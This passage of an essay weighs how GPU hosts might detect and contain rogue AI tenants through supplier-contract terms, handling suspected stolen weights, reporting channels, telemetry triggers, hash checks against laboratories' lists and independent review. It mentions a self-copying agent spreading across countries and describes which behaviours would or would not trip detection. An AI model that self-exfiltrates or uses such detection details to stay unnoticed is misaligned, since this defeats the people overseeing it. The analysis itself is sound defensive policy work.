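TensorDock's supplier agreement makes some allowance for this. If a host's security policy identifies malicious traffic and interrupts a customer's work, the interruption doesn't count as downtime, so the host avoids the usual penalty of five times the lost hourly earnings. The termination clause, however, is very poorly suited to dealing with a rogue AI. A host with documented evidence of illegal activity may ask to terminate, but then has to give TensorDock 14 days of free access to move the customer's data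 to another supplier. If the tenant is a rogue AI, that data may include the AI itself. Fourteen days is also a long time, given that Palisade's self-copying agent reached four countries in less than three hours.

TensorDock can suspend the account at once under its policy, so the host should contact the platform immediately. The platform has also reserved the right to report crimes that the host has promised not to disclose.

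If the weights appear to be stolen, the operator should avoid copying them unless the original is about to disappear. A hash or small fingerprint is enough to ask the laboratory whether the model is its own. Any copy should be encrypted and kept offline, with a record of everyone who has handled it. The operator shouldn't run the copy to see what it does, because that would restart a possibly dangerous model, and the laboratory can run the same tests on its original with better precautions.

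Holding the copy is also a legal risk, because someone who acquires a trade secret knowing that it was stolen can be liable for misappropriation. It is sensible to talk to a lawyer early, and US law explicitly protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

The laboratory shouldn't be the only one told about the discovery, since it may want to keep a theft quiet. The police or a national cybersecurity agency can demand account records, preserve evidence and warn victims. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public and developers to report critical AI safety incidents. But its definition of an incident covers loss of control only when someone has died or been injured, so an escaped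 model that was renting a GPU without hurting anyone might not qualify. A public announcement should wait until investigators have secured any other copies of the model.

### Rules that could make inspection acceptable

Several rules could answer parts of the legal and moral objections, and they work better together than separately.

| Rule | Objection it answers | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
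| Disclosure in the platform's terms | Tenants haven't agreed | Many won't read the terms, and other people in their data still haven't agreed |
| Written consent from the platform | The host is breaking its contract | More people know which machines are decoys |
| Telemetry first, content only after a defined trigger | Innocent customers lose their privacy | A quiet rogue AI may never cause a trigger |
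| Outside approval before reading content | The operator is judging its own case | Approval takes time, and the reviewers must keep the secret |
| Early deletion | Stored data can leak or attract demands for access | Evidence may be gone when somebody needs it |

A notice on a single listing would give the decoy away, but the platform could instead tell all its customers that any host might measure their workloads, and might inspect them in defined circumstances. That wouldn't reveal which machines were decoys. A cautious AI might avoid the whole platform after reading the notice, but it might do so even without one if it understood how containers work.

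A clause like this could also help under data protection law. In SF Compute's data-processing terms, the agreement counts as the customer's written instructions for handling personal data, so a customer who accepted a clear inspection clause would arguably have instructed the company to inspect. The customer still couldn't waive the rights of other people whose data was on the machine.

A trigger for inspection only protects tenants if the operator writes it down beforehand. "An attempt to leave the container" and "an attack on an outside computer" are fairly specific triggers, but "suspicious behaviour" could mean almost anything. A test that wrongly flagged 3.06% of innocent tenants would still leave about 97% of them unsearched.

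A host could also go further than measuring a workload without having a person read it. A program could compare the hashes of a tenant's model files with a list from the laboratories and report only whether any matched. This is still an inspection, because the program has to read the files, but no person sees their contents, and an ordinary customer's model should not match. The laboratories would need to trust whoever held the list, though hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights.

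Combined, the rules might work like this:

1. The operator records power, memory use and traffic volume for every tenant, and deletes the measurements after a month.
2. If a written trigger occurs, the operator blocks any attack at once and tells the platform.
3. An automatic check compares the model files with the laboratories' list.
4. A reviewer who doesn't work for the operator decides whether anyone may read the content, which parts and for how long.
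5. If the tenant turns out to be innocent, the operator deletes what it collected and the platform tells the tenant what happened.

The reviewer could be a university ethics board or a small panel that the platform pays but can't dismiss at will. Using the police is more complicated because, in the United States, a private host that searches a machine at the government's request can become the government's agent, and the constitutional limits on searches then apply. Police who suspect a particular tenant should get a warrant instead of asking the host to search.

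These rules would work best against a tenant that attacks others or tries to take over the host. An AI that paid its rent, ran a public model and harmed nobody would never reach the second step. To find such an AI, the operator would have to read the content of tenants it had no reason to suspect.

The operator could do that honestly by offering a discount to customers who agree to full inspection. A rogue AI would be unlikely to accept, and the volunteers wouldn't be typical of the market. But about 3,000 volunteers could show how often honest customers' files contain alarming notes about shutdown or survival. The operator needs to know that rate before it can judge other customers' files.
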